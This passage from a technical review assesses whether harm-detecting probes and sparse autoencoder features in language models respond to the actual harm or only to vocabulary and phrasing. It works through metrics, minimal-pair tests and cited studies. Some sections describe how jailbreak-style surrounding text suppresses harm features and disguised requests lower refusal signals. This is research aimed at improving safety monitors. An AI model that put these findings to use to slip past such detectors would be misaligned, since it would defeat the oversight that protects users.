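The drop in detection is convincing because the requests are the same in both conditions. Making the probe's internal layer 16 times wider didn't reliably fix it. The change raised detection to 78.0% for Llama, barely affected it for Mistral and lowered it to 55.7% for OLMo3.

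Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the missed prompts. In all 279 prompts with a located request, the probe's score passed 0.5 somewhere on the request but was below 0.5 at the last token. Doda concludes that the probe could detect evidence of harm earlier in the prompt but no longer could by the end. As a control, Doda sampled 100 plain harmful requests per model, and their average last-token scores were about 0.89 or higher.

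### The same high scores on harmless prompts

The XSTest results weaken this conclusion considerably. With maximum pooling, the probes flagged every prompt, harmless or harmful. For Llama, the average maximum on XSTest was 0.998, the same as on the located harmful requests. The average last-token score on XSTest was 0.229, so harmless prompts also had a high score followed by a low one. A map of a missed harmful prompt could show deep red on the request, as if the probe were responding to the harmful words, but the map of a harmless question had equally deep red somewhere.

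The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their training did not constrain their scores on other tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found a milder form of the same problem with directions for truthfulness and sentiment.

The comparison between the request and the last token is also uneven, because the request's score is the maximum over many tokens, while the last token has a single score. Suppose a probe gives a high score to a random 20% of tokens. A 15-token request then has a 96% chance of containing at least one high score (1 − 0.8^15), while the last token has a 20% chance of being high. Looking only at missed prompts widens the gap, because a prompt counts as missed when its last-token score is low.

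Doda also recognises that high scores in the middle of a prompt are unreliable on their own. To tell whether the probe responded to the request, a researcher would need scores from elsewhere in the same prompt, such as the highest score in each run of tokens as long as the request. A second comparison would replace the request with a harmless one of similar length. If the probe still reached 0.998, its high score on the harmful request would not be evidence that it had detected harm. The prompts in which Doda located the request may also be unusual, because this was possible only where the request's original tokens appeared unchanged, which was 35% of the missed prompts for Llama.

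Doda's alternative to maximum pooling uses the whole sequence of hidden states. It compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers and fits two simple statistical models, one to sequences from plain harmful prompts and one to sequences from harmless prompts. It flags a new prompt if the model fitted to harmful prompts matches its sequence sufficiently better than the other model does. This method detected 97% to 98% of the longer harmful prompts, including 236 of Llama's 250 misses. It flagged 9.5% of XSTest prompts for Llama, 15.0% for Mistral and 6.0% for OLMo3.

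The hidden states across a prompt therefore contain useful information that the last-token probe missed. But the test didn't include harmless requests inside the same kind of longer prompt, so the detection scores can't show whether the method is responding partly to the unusual text around the request.

### Scores before, on and after the span

Reporting these three regions separately preserves the differences between the features in the burglary message. The table gives each feature's highest activation:

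| | Before the span | On the span | On the last full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Feature B | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature C | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Activations before the span cannot be a response to it, because the model has not yet processed those words. Feature B's activation on "how" would still be 7 if the request ended with "bake some bread" instead.

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, using only the first token's hidden state gave an F1 of 80.6 for Llama-8B. Because of the same limit, a first token contains no information about the rest of the request, so this score must come from differences in how the texts begin, from the proportion of harmful texts in the test set, or from both. The last token's F1 of 86.3 is less impressive because it is only 5.7 points higher.

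Before looking at any maps, researchers should choose an allowed lag for activations after the span, such as two tokens or the distance to the end of the sentence. They should also report the result without the lag, so that readers can see how much difference it makes. Feature C, for example, misses the burglary with no lag but detects it with a lag of one token. The acceptable lag also depends on the use. A detector that checks a complete prompt can wait for the full stop, but one that has to stop an answer as the model writes it may not be able to wait for the end of a long sentence.

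Allowing a longer lag after the risky words makes it easier for the wrong features to pass the test. If the window always extends to the end of the sentence, a feature for sentence-ending punctuation will pass on every harmful text. Applying the same window to harmless versions of the texts exposes such a feature, because it will be just as active in them.

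## Whether a feature follows the harm or only the vocabulary

Suppose a feature has an activation of 7 on "pipe bomb" in "Give me steps for building a pipe bomb" and zero on every other word. If the marked span is "pipe bomb", the feature's within-text AUROC is 1.0. But if it also has an activation of 7 on the same words in "The museum removed the pipe bomb from its display", it is a keyword feature, which responds to a word associated with harm whether or not the text is harmful. It would be wrong to call it a feature for dangerous requests, even though the first map correctly shows where it activates.

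Within-text AUROC compares tokens only inside harmful texts, so testing on more harmful texts can't show whether a feature follows the harm or only the vocabulary. Detection scores can show this only if the harmless test texts use the same vocabulary. A keyword feature can therefore have both a high detection score and good grounding, the combination in the best row of the table that followed the NExT-Guard study, and still flag harmless text that uses the same words, such as a museum catalogue.

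### Biology terms in harmless prompts

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* examines this problem in probes that detect harmful intent involving biological and chemical weapons, where legitimate experts use many of the same terms as attackers. It starts from an existing probe that scores every token and averages the scores over each run of 16 tokens. Training gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring runs. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this probe averaged an AUROC of 97.40% across two biology test sets.

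That figure is little help in judging how the probe performs when false alarms must be rare. The researchers also measured the area under the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. On this measure, the same probe scored only 65.35%. The training data already included plenty of harmless biology, so the researchers attributed much of the weak performance to the training objective, which lets a few high-scoring tokens determine the result.

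To isolate the effect of vocabulary, the researchers combined 64 biology keywords, such as the names of toxins and dangerous agents, with 12 neutral contexts, including crossword clues, typo corrections, translations and questions about a word's origin. One language model wrote a prompt for each combination, and another rated how suspicious the prompt looked. The researchers built the test set from the 448 prompts with the lowest possible rating, "clearly innocent".

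Every probe did worse on this set than on the ordinary biology tests. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier dropped by a similar amount, so the weakness isn't limited to small probes. But the set tests only for false alarms. Harmful requests that contain none of the 64 keywords would show whether the detectors also miss harm.

The researchers also plotted scores token by token for a few texts. In one, a novelist asks for believable names for fictional diseases and suggests "Neo-Ebola". The original probe flags the message, which the researchers attribute to the invented name.

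For each token, the plots show the share of harmful exchanges that the detector would miss if its threshold were set at that token's score. A value of 0.4 on a harmless word would mean that the word outscores the highest point in 40% of the harmful exchanges. This puts every text on the same scale, which avoids the problem with scaling each map to its own maximum. But each new token contributes only 10% of the smoothed score, so a peak may come several words after its cause. Replacing "Neo-Ebola" with an invented name that resembles no real disease would test the explanation more directly.

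### Requiring several windows to agree

To fix this, the researchers changed the probe's training so that a text's score is the average of its eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. This trains the probe to give high scores to several windows in a harmful text and low scores to even the most suspicious windows in a harmless one. A second loss term penalises uneven window scores in harmless texts, which discourages isolated spikes.

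On the biology tests with Llama, the agreement rule raised the score at low false-positive rates from 65.35% to 78.83%, and the penalty raised it further to 82.15%. Ordinary AUROC rose only 0.81 points, from 97.40% to 98.21%, but this removed 31% of the remaining error. On the keyword set, the new probe scored higher than the original by 1.53 AUROC points with Llama and 2.66 with Qwen3-8B. It ranked second among the methods on that set with both models, and did worse on it than on the ordinary tests.

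Because the windows overlap, a single keyword can satisfy the rule on its own. If one token scores 32 and all the others score 0, each of the 16 windows containing that token averages 2, so the average of the eight highest windows is also 2. The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the probe now requires separate pieces of evidence.

Even separate windows could agree for the wrong reason. Most of the probes also flagged users asking for advice on a video game about spreading a disease. These conversations contain alarming terms throughout, so many windows score highly. The researchers acknowledge a similar weakness in long professional conversations dense with technical terms. Agreement between windows can rule out an isolated word as the cause, but it can't distinguish a harmful plan from a harmless discussion of the same subject.

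### How selection favours keyword features

Some ways of searching for a safety feature are likely to find a keyword feature. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for features they could use to make GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B less toxic. They ran a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through each model, then took the five features with the highest activations and the ten that were active on the most tokens. They discarded those whose Neuronpedia explanations seemed irrelevant, which left three to eight features per layer for each method.

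A list of swear words has no speaker, target or purpose, so a feature for insults that depend on context has nothing to respond to, while a feature for the words themselves can be active on nearly every token. The list also doesn't show how a feature behaves when someone quotes a swear word or asks what it means. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss context-dependent toxicity. The method suits their narrow definition of toxicity, which covers profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks, but it would be a poor way to find a feature for threats or harassment.

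Examples from Goyal and colleagues suggest that their chosen features respond to words in harmless text too. They asked an instruction-tuned version of Gemma about the history of swear words and the harm done by slurs, and altered its hidden states only at tokens where a chosen feature passed a threshold. The model still answered the questions, but some of the offensive words came out censored or garbled. Goyal and colleagues regard this as the ideal outcome for a filter. But it also means the features passed the threshold in educational answers, and those activations would be false alarms in an abuse detector.

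Choosing features by comparing whole texts can still select ones that follow only the vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that seem to represent reasoning. They selected these features much as Fang and colleagues did for NExT-Guard, by comparing each feature's highest activations in texts with and without reasoning. Reasoning texts often contain words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature for one of those words can rank highly.

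They also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour such words. In their simplified model, the hidden state for a reasoning text is

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a word that recurs in these texts, and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, spread at random over k − 1 other directions, and b is its overall strength. The SAE looks for activations z that minimise

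‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W are the k directions, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activation. The best solution reduces the size of each coordinate by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

Suppose a and b are both 1, g is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.6. The word's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.7. The other coordinates have a typical size of 0.1, so nearly all of them are below the cutoff of 0.3 and become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that implies at most 0.3% of the varied part's squared length survives on average.

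In a safety setting, the recurring word might be "bomb", and the varied part might be the many ways of asking for help with an attack. But the argument assumes that harm has no stable direction. If the language model has one, the penalty would preserve it as it preserves the word. This is a serious possibility, given the evidence in the previous section that hidden states group by harmfulness. Ma and colleagues present their model as a motivation for experiments, and only an experiment on a particular feature can show whether it follows the harm or the vocabulary.

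### Changing one part of the text at a time

Researchers can use minimal pairs to change only the span, change only its surroundings, or keep the key word but change its meaning. The table shows how three kinds of feature should respond to variations of the burglary request. "Active" means the feature has a high activation somewhere in the text.

| Text | Change | Harm feature | Keyword feature for "break into" | Request-phrasing feature |
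|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how to break into her house" | None | Active | Active | Active |
| "Tell me how to get to her house" | Harmless span | Quiet | Quiet | Active |
| "Tell me how to pick her lock and rob her" | Same kind of harm in other words | Active | Quiet | Active |
| "I plan to break into her house tonight" | New surroundings, still harmful | Active | Active | Quiet |
| "Police stopped a man who tried to break into her house" | New surroundings, now harmless | Quiet | Active | Quiet |
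| "Tell me how to break into publishing" | Harmless sense of the key phrase | Quiet | Active | Active |

The original request can't distinguish the features, and no single change to it identifies all of them. The news sentence about the police is especially useful because it also separates the harm feature from a feature for burglary as a topic. Those two features would match in every other row, but only the topic feature would be active on this one.

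The two requests in the publishing example are identical through "break into", so every feature has the same activations on those words and can differ only from the next word, "her" or "publishing", onward. Even a good burglary feature might be active on "break into" in both requests, because burglary is still a likely continuation at that point. Testing whether a feature uses context on "break into" requires putting the clue before the phrase, as in "My novel is finished. Tell me how to break into publishing."

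One pair tests only one phrase, so researchers need many pairs with different words and kinds of harm. They can then count how often the feature scores higher on the harmful version. If both versions in each pair contain the keyword, a pure keyword feature should score higher on the harmful one about 50% of the time, counting ties as half.

Wang and colleagues ran a version of these tests on whole texts, using probes that read the last token. They asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of test prompts but keep their structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it rephrase the harmless prompts. The table shows how many harmless versions of AdvBench prompts the probes flagged as harmful.

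| Model | Harmless content, original phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Most of the alarms still occurred when the harm was removed but stopped when the phrasing changed. The probes therefore relied heavily on phrasing, like the request-phrasing feature in the table of swaps. Their results on XSTest showed that they also raised false alarms on harmless questions containing alarming words, so one detector can have both faults.

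The test has some weaknesses. The probes were trained on prompts from the same collection, so the altered prompts may have closely resembled their training examples. The replacement "make a bread" is also ungrammatical, and odd wording could affect the hidden states. A researcher should check that the replacement reads naturally and is about as long as the original.

Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers that count words and short phrases, with no access to a language model's hidden states. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% across the datasets and was mostly above 95%. Vocabulary and phrasing were therefore enough to do well on these datasets, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on them too. A word-counting baseline takes little compute to run, and if it matches a probe's detection score, that score is weak evidence that the probe responds to harm rather than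 vocabulary.

### Adding the suspected words to harmless text

A related test adds the words a feature seems to respond to. Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate reasoning feature was most active. They inserted three of these tokens, or a few short phrases, into texts without reasoning and measured the change in the feature's maximum activation. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the candidates became active after the insertion.

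For the remaining features, a language model searched for texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning texts that did not. No feature passed all the tests. This standard is strict, because a thorough search may find a few exceptions to any useful detector. The share of ordinary texts that cause errors matters more in practice.

The insertion test also compares the altered text only with the original harmless text, not with harmful text. Suppose a weapons feature's activation averages 0.1 on harmless texts, 0.3 after someone inserts "bomb", and 8 on real requests for weapons. The increase of 0.2 could be a large statistical effect if the activations vary little, but the feature would hardly be a keyword feature. A safety version of the test should therefore also report the activation after insertion as a share of the activation on harmful texts, which is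 about 4% here.

### The same harmful words in two contexts

So far, silence on a text has counted as a sign that the feature found no harm there. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, give a reason to doubt this. Their method, CC-Delta, compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a longer prompt designed to get past the model's safety training. For each feature, they compute

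d = (mean activation on the request alone) − (mean activation on the same tokens in the longer prompt)

The method leaves the tokens of the surrounding prompt out of both averages, so it measures only how context changes the activations on an identically worded span. The analysis used 2,020 pairs. It excluded features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, because those changes probably reflected formatting, and kept the features that shifted consistently in one direction.

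In Llama-3.1-8B, the 25 highest-ranked features were all less active on the request when it was inside the longer prompt, and only six were active there at all. The top feature's activation fell from 11.9 to 2.7 and the next one's from 11.1 to zero, though the request was just as harmful. A map of the longer prompt could therefore show no activation on the harmful request because the surrounding text had suppressed the feature.

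It isn't clear how many of these features represent harm. The descriptions of the top features mention free speech, web links, musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java code, and Assogba and colleagues say that individual features remain difficult to interpret. The 12 highest-ranked features also had similar means on the bare requests, between 10.8 and 11.9, although they are apparently unrelated. The similarity could have a shared cause, perhaps the request's position near the start of the text. Putting the same requests inside harmless text of similar length would show how much of the drop came from position alone.

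The selected features were useful for defence. Assogba and colleagues shifted them back towards their values on the bare requests while the model was answering. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the safety score from 53.3 to 70.4 and lowered none of three measures of general ability by more than 10 points. It also helped against kinds of attack that they had not used to choose the features. The balance between safety and general ability was worse when they chose features by comparing all the tokens of the two prompts instead of only the shared ones, so matching the tokens evidently helped to find relevant features.

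*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) distinguishes a feature that the input doesn't drive from one that the input drives but other active features suppress. Both look blank on an activation map. When a feature is inactive on a harmful span, a researcher can run the request without the surrounding text. If the feature activates, the results show that it covers this kind of harm and that something about the longer text changed its response. If it stays inactive, that suggests it doesn't cover this kind of harm.

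### What switching a feature off can add

Swap tests can't show that the model uses a feature, which researchers test by altering it. In ablation, they set the feature's activation to zero. In steering, they add or subtract a multiple of the feature's direction:

h′ = h − α v_f

Here v_f is the feature's column of the decoder matrix, and α sets the strength of the change. Ablation has no effect on a token where the feature is inactive, but steering can alter every token.

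Goyal and colleagues tested ablation and steering on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. An automatic classifier scored the continuations' toxicity from 0 to 1. Ablation lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Strong steering brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero but made nearly all its continuations incoherent. Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 while its fluency stayed fairly stable. Toxicity results like these need to be reported with fluency, because incoherent text is rarely toxic.

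These experiments are evidence that the features influence what the models write. They provide much less evidence about grounding, because steering uses only the decoder direction, while the activations on a map come from the encoder. A feature could be active on greetings, and subtracting its decoder direction everywhere could still suppress swearing.

The effect of ablating a feature depends on where the feature is active, but ablation still can't distinguish a harm feature from a keyword feature. Suppose a model refuses requests about bombs partly because of a feature for the word "bomb". Ablating that feature would make refusals less likely, just as ablating a real harm feature would. The model would be relying on a crude signal that might also make it refuse the museum's question about its exhibit.

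A failed ablation is hard to interpret too, because other features may have the same effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Some SAE features responded strongly to particular names. The model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits, averaged 3.73, and ablating one of these features reduced it by 0.7. But when Munigety ablated 15 such features together, the model was still right on 98% of the prompts.

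The features that distinguished the names most sharply tended to influence the output less, with a correlation of −0.56. In sentences with new names or wording, the features' effects weakened substantially even where their activations remained similar. These results come from one small model on one task, but they show that a clear activation pattern does not reliably indicate how much a feature influences the output.

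### Separate features for harm and refusal

The distinction between detection and influence matters particularly for refusal, because a feature that makes a model refuse may be active on harmful requests without representing their content. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for features that influence refusal in chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, repeating the search for seven categories of harm. They treated features that appeared in every category as refusal features and those specific to some categories as harm features.

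They then turned the harm features down and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. The refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with only 5% and 19% after changing a much larger set of random features. The harm features therefore seem to come earlier in the process and help activate the refusal features, which peak on the closing tokens of the chat template.

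A map of a refusal feature should therefore look badly grounded, with little activation on the dangerous words and a peak on the template. The feature may still work as intended, but it is a risky basis for a detector. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests that the models refused with disguised versions that the models answered. In Llama, the disguise lowered the activation of the refusal features by 40% and of the harm features by only 10%. A detector based on the harm features would therefore have kept more of its signal when the model failed to refuse. The advantage was smaller in Gemma, where activation fell by 73% for the refusal features and 49% for the harm features.

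Researchers still need a swap test to justify the name "harm feature". Yeo and colleagues chose the name based on the categories a feature appeared in and its effect on refusal, but a keyword feature for "bomb" could meet both conditions. Ablating a feature only at chosen tokens would combine the two kinds of evidence. A researcher could set the feature to zero on the word "bomb" alone, first in a request for instructions and then in a harmless question that the model wrongly refuses. If both refusals became less likely, the model would be using the feature to respond to the word. If only the first did, and the feature was inactive in the harmless question, the case for a harm feature would be much stronger.

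## Scoring a feature against spans marked by people

Once someone has marked the risky span in a text, a short calculation can measure how closely a feature's activations match it. A map gives only an impression of that match, and swap tests compare activations between texts rather than within one.

### Five measures on one request

Let v_t be the activation on token t, S the set of tokens in the marked span, and H the set of tokens on which the activation passes a chosen cutoff. Five measures cover different aspects of grounding:

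- **Share inside the span** is the sum of v_t over S divided by the sum of v_t over the whole text.
- **Overlap**, or intersection over union, is |H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either.
- **Within-text AUROC** compares every token in the span with every token outside it. It is the fraction of these pairs in which the span token has the higher activation, with ties counted as half.
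- **Average precision** goes down the tokens from the highest activation to the lowest. It is Σ (R_k − R_(k−1)) P_k, where P_k is the fraction of tokens so far that are in the span and R_k is the fraction of the span found so far. Tied tokens enter together.
- **Onset lag** is the position of the first token in H minus the position of the first token in S.

The request "Thanks for yesterday. Tell me how to break into her house" has 12 tokens, and the last four, "break into her house", are the marked span. Feature A has activations of 1, 3, 6, 4 and 7 on "to break into her house". Feature B has activations of 5, 4, 7, 6 and 2 on "Tell me how to break". In the table, any activation above zero counts as active, and the last column shows a useless feature that has the same activation on every token.

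| | Feature A | Feature B | Equal on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside the span | 20/21 = 0.95 | 2/24 = 0.08 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Overlap | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/8 = 0.13 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Within-text AUROC | 32/32 = 1.00 | 10/32 = 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Onset lag | −1 | −4 | −8 |

In feature B's AUROC, each tie counts as half a point. The feature's activation of 2 on "break" is higher than the four zeros in "Thanks for yesterday." and lower than its activations on the other four outside tokens, which gives 4 points. Its zeros on "into", "her" and "house" each tie with the same four zeros, and these 12 ties add 6 points. The total is 10 out of 32 possible points, an AUROC of about 0.31.

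### How each measure can mislead

A feature with an activation of 7 on "house" and zero everywhere else has a perfect share, although it misses three of the four marked tokens. Its overlap is only 0.25 and its AUROC is 0.63. Share therefore favours features that are active on very few tokens. It also requires non-negative activations, so it doesn't suit a probe's raw scores, which can be negative.

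Missed tokens and extra tokens both lower the overlap, but it also depends on the activation cutoff. Feature A's overlap is 0.80 when any activation counts, 1.00 with a cutoff at 30% of the feature's maximum activation, and 0.50 with a cutoff at 60%. Researchers who try several cutoffs on the test texts can report the one that gives the highest overlap.

AUROC needs no cutoff, but it ignores the size of the activations. A feature that activates at 0.01 on the span and zero elsewhere scores 1.0, and so can a keyword feature. Irrelevant text can also raise the score. Adding 100 harmless tokens before the request, with feature B inactive on all of them, raises its AUROC from 0.31 to 0.60, although it still responds to the wrong words. Its average precision falls to 0.08, but the chance level falls further, to 0.04, so feature B now scores about twice chance. Its share stays at 0.08. Comparing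 the span only with the rest of its own sentence avoids the problem. Feature A still scores 1.0, and feature B scores 0.

Onset lag is a useful measure for a monitor that must stop an answer in time, but a higher cutoff can hide early activations. Feature A's lag is −1 when any activation counts, 0 when the cutoff is 2, and 3 when the cutoff is 7. A text counts as a miss if the feature never passes the cutoff.

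### A gate tested on 2,000 comments

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, measured localisation for a small classifier of toxic language. They built it to control steering. Ordinary steering changes the hidden state at every token with the same strength, which can damage harmless text. Their method, DSAS, adds a gate at each layer that sets the strength for each token:

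t′ = (1 − h) t + h T(t)

Here t is the original hidden state, T(t) is the fully steered state, and h is the gate's output. The gate is a linear probe followed by a function that maps the probe's score to a value between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained the gates on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence because they had no token labels, and because it is often unclear which tokens make a sentence toxic. For a linear probe, the score of the average equals the average of the token scores:

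w · h̄ + b = (1/K) Σ (w · h_k + b)

In this equation, h_k is the hidden state at token k, K is the number of tokens, and h̄ is the average hidden state. A ten-token sentence with an average score of 2 could have 2 on every token, or 20 on the insult and zero elsewhere.

To find out which pattern the gates had learned, the researchers applied them unchanged to the 2,000 test posts of Toxic Spans, a collection of online comments in which people had marked the toxic words. They averaged each token's gate values across layers and counted the token as toxic if most of its characters were inside a marked span.

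| | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AUROC | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Within-toxic AUROC | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average precision per post | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Chance level for average precision | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The global AUROC compares toxic tokens with non-toxic tokens from all the posts, so it mixes detection with localisation. Suppose a gate gives 0.9 to every token of a ten-token post with two toxic tokens, and 0.1 to every token of a ten-token post with none. Each toxic token ties with eight non-toxic tokens and beats ten, so the global AUROC is 0.78, even though the gate does not separate the toxic tokens from the rest of their post. Within the toxic post, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

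In this test, the two figures are almost identical. One likely reason is that earlier raters had judged every post in the collection toxic, including those with no marked span. The global figure therefore involves little comparison with harmless text.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe the result as "preferential rather than exact localization". This fairly describes an AUROC of 0.70, which means that a marked token outscores an unmarked one about 70% of the time. The measured localization is weaker than their heatmaps suggest. The heatmaps show high gate values on the toxic parts of three prompts and low values on three Wikipedia passages, and from these alone they had concluded that the high values were "correctly localized".

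The test is demanding in some ways, because the gates were trained without token labels or any text from this collection. Weighting the layers by their accuracy, or dropping the weaker ones, didn't change the result. But it isn't clear whether the researchers calculated the within-toxic AUROC post by post or pooled the tokens of all the toxic posts. Pooling can raise the score of a gate that doesn't distinguish toxic words from the other words in a post. Suppose there are two ten-token posts, the first with five toxic tokens and the second with one, and a gate gives 0.9 to every token of the first and 0.4 to every token of the second. The pooled AUROC is 0.74. Average precision doesn't have this problem, because the researchers calculated it for each post. It was more than three times the chance level in all three models, so the gates located toxic words to some extent.

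The larger Qwen model was the best at detecting toxic comments but tied for the lowest localisation score, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. On 600 other comments, the same gates separated toxic from harmless texts with an AUROC of 0.84 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.88 for the larger Qwen model. In a separate experiment with an image generator, where the aim was to blur only a chosen object, DSAS usually picked out the right images but blurred them diffusely.

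### How people marked the toxic words

The meaning of these scores depends on how people marked the text. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) made Toxic Spans for a public competition, described in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*. They took about 30,000 reader comments from the Civil Comments platform that most raters had judged toxic, and paid annotators to highlight the word sequences that made them toxic. Annotators who thought a comment was harmless, or toxic as a whole, ticked a box and highlighted nothing. Each test comment had three to seven annotators, and a character counted as toxic if the majority had highlighted it.

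The test posts average 186 characters, and the marked spans only 7.9, about one word. Training spans average 13.1 characters. Most are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Salemi, Sabri and colleagues, 2021) reports an average span of 2.29 words in comments of about 35 words, with a range from one word to 176.

Some marks are plainly wrong. Salemi and colleagues print a comment that calls people "liars" and "thugs", but the marked text is "r one th", a fragment of "for one thing". If each word were a token, the majority-of-characters rule in the DSAS test would count "one" as toxic and both insults as harmless. A feature active only on the insults would get the worst possible share.

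Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, found that about 90% of the annotated spans matched word boundaries. The rest had faults such as an extra space, a single stray letter or a missing first letter. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs removed the spaces and stray letters and extended partly marked words to full words. Without this cleaning, their system's F1 fell from 69.7% to 66.4%, a larger drop than when they removed any other component they tested. Annotators also followed different conventions, with some marking a whole expression such as "pieces of crap" and others leaving out the "of".

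A more serious problem is that the marks can reflect prejudice. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs took a comment about race and swapped "black" with "white" and "Mexican" with "American". Their trained model marked "black" as toxic in both versions but never "white", and marked "immigrants" only after "Mexican". They attribute this to the many racist comments in the data, where terms for some groups often appear in toxic passages. A feature that responds to the mention of an ethnic group could therefore get a better grounding score from such marks, even though it would be harmful as a detector.

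### How far annotators agree

Agreement between people limits how high a meaningful score can be. Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.61 on an initial 35 posts and stayed above 0.55 in larger samples.

In an invented example, two annotators each mark 10% of a text's characters and agree on 93% of all the characters. By chance they would agree on about 82%, so kappa is 0.11/0.18, or 0.61. Both have marked 6.5% of the text and at least one has marked 13.5%, so their overlap is 6.5/13.5, or only 0.48. A feature with an overlap of 0.45 against either person's marks would match them nearly as well as the other person does, although 0.45 sounds poor. Reporting the overlap between annotators next to the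 feature's score would make this clear.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a comment is toxic at all. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, gave 87 of the posts to five annotators each. The average kappa was 0.65 on the 31 posts that all five considered toxic, 0.55 on the 51 that a majority considered toxic, and 0.48 on all 87. Restricting the sample to texts that everyone considers harmful should give more consistent marks, but the feature's score then applies only to clear cases.

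### Harmful texts with no harmful words

In the 2022 release of Toxic Spans, about 5,000 of the 11,000 toxic posts have no agreed span. One post complains about people from Portland moving to California and "ruining the culture". The message is hostile, but no particular word makes it so. The majority rule also leaves a post with no span when three annotators each mark a different word.

Some requests are harmful only as a whole. In "She's asleep by eleven. Which window is quietest to open from outside?", each phrase is ordinary on its own. If an annotator marks the entire message, every active feature has a share of 1.0. If the annotator marks nothing, the share is always zero. AUROC is undefined in both cases because it needs tokens both inside and outside the span. Researchers can still compare the feature's activations on the whole message with those on a harmless version, but they can't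 calculate a localisation score.

Leaving such texts out is reasonable if their number is reported with the score. An AUROC of 0.9 on the half of a dataset that contains explicit insults gives no information about the other half. Systems can also respond to the wrong part of a hostile comment. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) found that language models tend to mark the target of an insult as part of the toxic span, and find fewer explicitly toxic words than word lists do.

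### The shortest possible span

Annotators need a rule for where a span begins and ends, and the choice of rule can change the scores substantially. One rule is to mark the fewest words that someone would have to replace to make the text harmless. In the burglary request, those words are "break into", since replacing them with "get to" is enough. A broader rule would also mark "how to", because those words turn the phrase into a request for instructions. The table shows the scores under each rule for the same activations.

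| Marked span | Feature A: share, overlap, AUROC | Feature B: share, overlap, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "break into" | 0.43, 0.40, 0.85 | 0.08, 0.17, 0.45 |
| "break into her house" | 0.95, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.08, 0.13, 0.31 |
| "how to break into her house" | 1.00, 0.83, 0.92 | 0.63, 0.38, 0.61 |

Using the shortest span cuts feature A's share by more than half, because its activations on "her" and "house" count as errors. A left-to-right model doesn't have enough context to tell that the request is about a burglary until it reaches these tokens, so the rule penalises a feature that activates only once that context is available. Using the longest span raises feature B's AUROC above chance, even though feature B responds to the phrasing of the request.

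Short spans also favour keyword features, because the shortest sufficient span is often a single alarming word. In the Toxic Spans competition, a list of words that appeared often inside the training spans but not outside them reached an F1 of 65.0%, compared with 70.8% for the best system and 12.2% for random marks. The DSAS test didn't include a word list, so we can't tell from its AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76 whether the gates responded to anything beyond familiar insults. Scoring a word list on the same tokens would take little extra work.

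One remedy is to mark two spans, a core that every annotator considers harmful and a wider region that some would include. Tokens inside the wider region but outside the core don't count toward the score. If the core is "break into" and the wider region is "break into her house", feature A has an AUROC of 1.0 and feature B has an AUROC of 0.38.

### Better detectors with worse localisation

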